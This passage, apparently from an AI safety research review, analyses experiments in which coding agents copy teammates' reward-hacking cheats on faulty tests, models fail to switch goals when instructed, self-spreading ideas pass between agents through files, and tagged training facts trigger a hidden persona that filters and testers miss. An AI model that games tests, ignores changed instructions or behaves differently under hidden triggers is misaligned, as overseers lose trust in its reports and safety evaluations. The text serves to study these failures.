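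Models differ greatly in this respect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid points out this result and suggests that how the models rank may depend on the setting.

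### Telling recognition from a new goal

The two explanations lead to different expectations in three respects:

| | The model recognised a stored pattern | The model learned a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar goals | Examples have a broad effect only if they resemble something from training | Consistent examples can establish a goal that appears nowhere in training |
| Persistence | The change fades when the situation no longer resembles the pattern | The change carries over to situations that don't resemble the examples |
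| Reversal | A few signs that a different pattern applies are enough | Signs of a different situation aren't enough without evidence against the goal itself |

The failure with cities, dishes and birds is only weak evidence for recognition, because those examples didn't describe a goal. Hitler's views and cheating on tests are both familiar from human writing. A stronger test, which none of these experiments ran, would use an invented goal, such as moving every object into an odd-numbered room, and show the model many choices that serve it. If the model then pursued the goal in a new setting where doing so broke its instructions, recognition would be a much less plausible explanation.

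Vaid tested whether the cheating persisted by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When this problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. A new goal would explain the difference, but so would recognition, because the accepted cheat was still in the agent's context as evidence that cheating was acceptable there.

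In another experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes. The rates were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group. Most of the effect therefore depended on the conversation itself. One might expect an agent that had adopted cheating as a goal to pass it on more effectively, though the agents had no particular reason to expect that their notes would pass it on.

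A model can also persist in a behaviour against a direct instruction without having formed a new goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models trade stocks for 15 steps with instructions to maximise profit, then rewrote the instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The models that failed had been told their original goal explicitly, so they may only have continued the pattern of their earlier actions.

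Files can carry a change beyond a single context. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers gave one agent an idea that encouraged its own spread. The agent passed it to others in ordinary messages, and agents wrote files that preserved it after their contexts were cleared. Either explanation is consistent with this, because an agent that reads such a file can recognise the idea or learn it afresh. Agents explicitly warned about such ideas resisted them.

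**Reversal.** The belief-dynamics formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence recognition should need. In the worked example, 25 examples raise the log odds of the persona from −6 to 4. If counterexamples carry the same weight and the same discount applies, adding eight of them gives

−6 + 2(25 − 8)/√33 ≈ −0.1

which brings the probability back to just under 50%. Undoing the change takes far fewer examples than producing it, because the model's prior also favours its ordinary behaviour. The results of Personascope agree with this in a general way, since in-context personas usually gave way when someone asked the model to step out of character.

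However, a change can be hard to reverse without involving a new goal. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its context with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. These answers restored 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the data, but only 14% when it had been fine-tuned for five. They explain this by adding a term for fine-tuning to the log odds. In both cases, fine-tuning had made a familiar persona the model's default.

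The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted. The difference makes sense if agents are judging what the system tolerates, because the acceptance contradicts the warning.

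Recognition better explains the persona results, and familiar behaviour combined with new information about grading can explain most of the cheating. None of the results requires assuming that the model acquired a goal from its context, but the experiments weren't designed to detect such a goal.

### What tests of a frozen model cover

Frozen weights don't guarantee that safety test results will last, though testers often assume they do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant that passes its tests before release, and states that the results remain valid if the model is frozen because interaction with users doesn't change it. Interaction doesn't change the weights, but gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time in a team, with the same weights.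 Tests of lone agents would have been accurate for that setting but wouldn't have shown how the model behaved in teams.

In the worked example, a tester could easily miss such a change. With no examples in the context, the persona would appear in about 0.2% of answers, so a tester who asked 200 questions would probably not see it. After 16 examples, it would appear in 88% of answers.

Even testers with a full list of a model's stored patterns would need to know which contexts trigger them. Berczi and colleagues mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged, ordinary assistant answers. Llama then answered as Hitler when a question carried the tag and stayed much closer to its normal behaviour when it didn't. A tester who never used the tag would have seen a mostly normal assistant. Their 90 facts can form more than 600 million different sets of six. Content filters are of limited help because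 each fact is harmless. Kim and colleagues report that filters flagged 3% of contexts containing such facts, compared with 24–33% of direct instructions to adopt the persona.

A test result covers the contexts testers tried and any others they have good reason to think will have the same effect. This holds whether the model recognises stored patterns or learns new goals.

Small differences between contexts can determine whether misaligned behaviour spreads. Vaid placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Someone who had tested only the second problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

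A formula like Bigelow and colleagues' might help testers predict behaviour in contexts they haven't tried. Its predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97, but only the steering strengths were new. The researchers had already used the same personas and context lengths, so testers can't yet rely on the formula to predict from short contexts what a model will do in much longer ones.

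*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes testing how behaviour develops over time. Testers would put a system through long simulated interactions, pause its learning at intervals, and measure what it can do and how it tends to behave. They would then use the records to train monitors that forecast how a deployed system will change. The proposal covers adaptation through the context, stored memory and changes to the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that forecasts could fail if tiny differences in input grow into large differences in behaviour. A system might also settle into several distinct kinds of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations.

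Agents that keep learning after release make the problem harder. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argues that developers can't assume the results of evaluating a static model at release will hold once the model starts to change. Current evaluations are also too expensive to repeat continually. Chan counts in-context learning as an existing, weak form of continual learning. If developers ran evaluations repeatedly, an agent that retains what it learns could also adapt to them, making a good score a poorer guide to how it behaves elsewhere.
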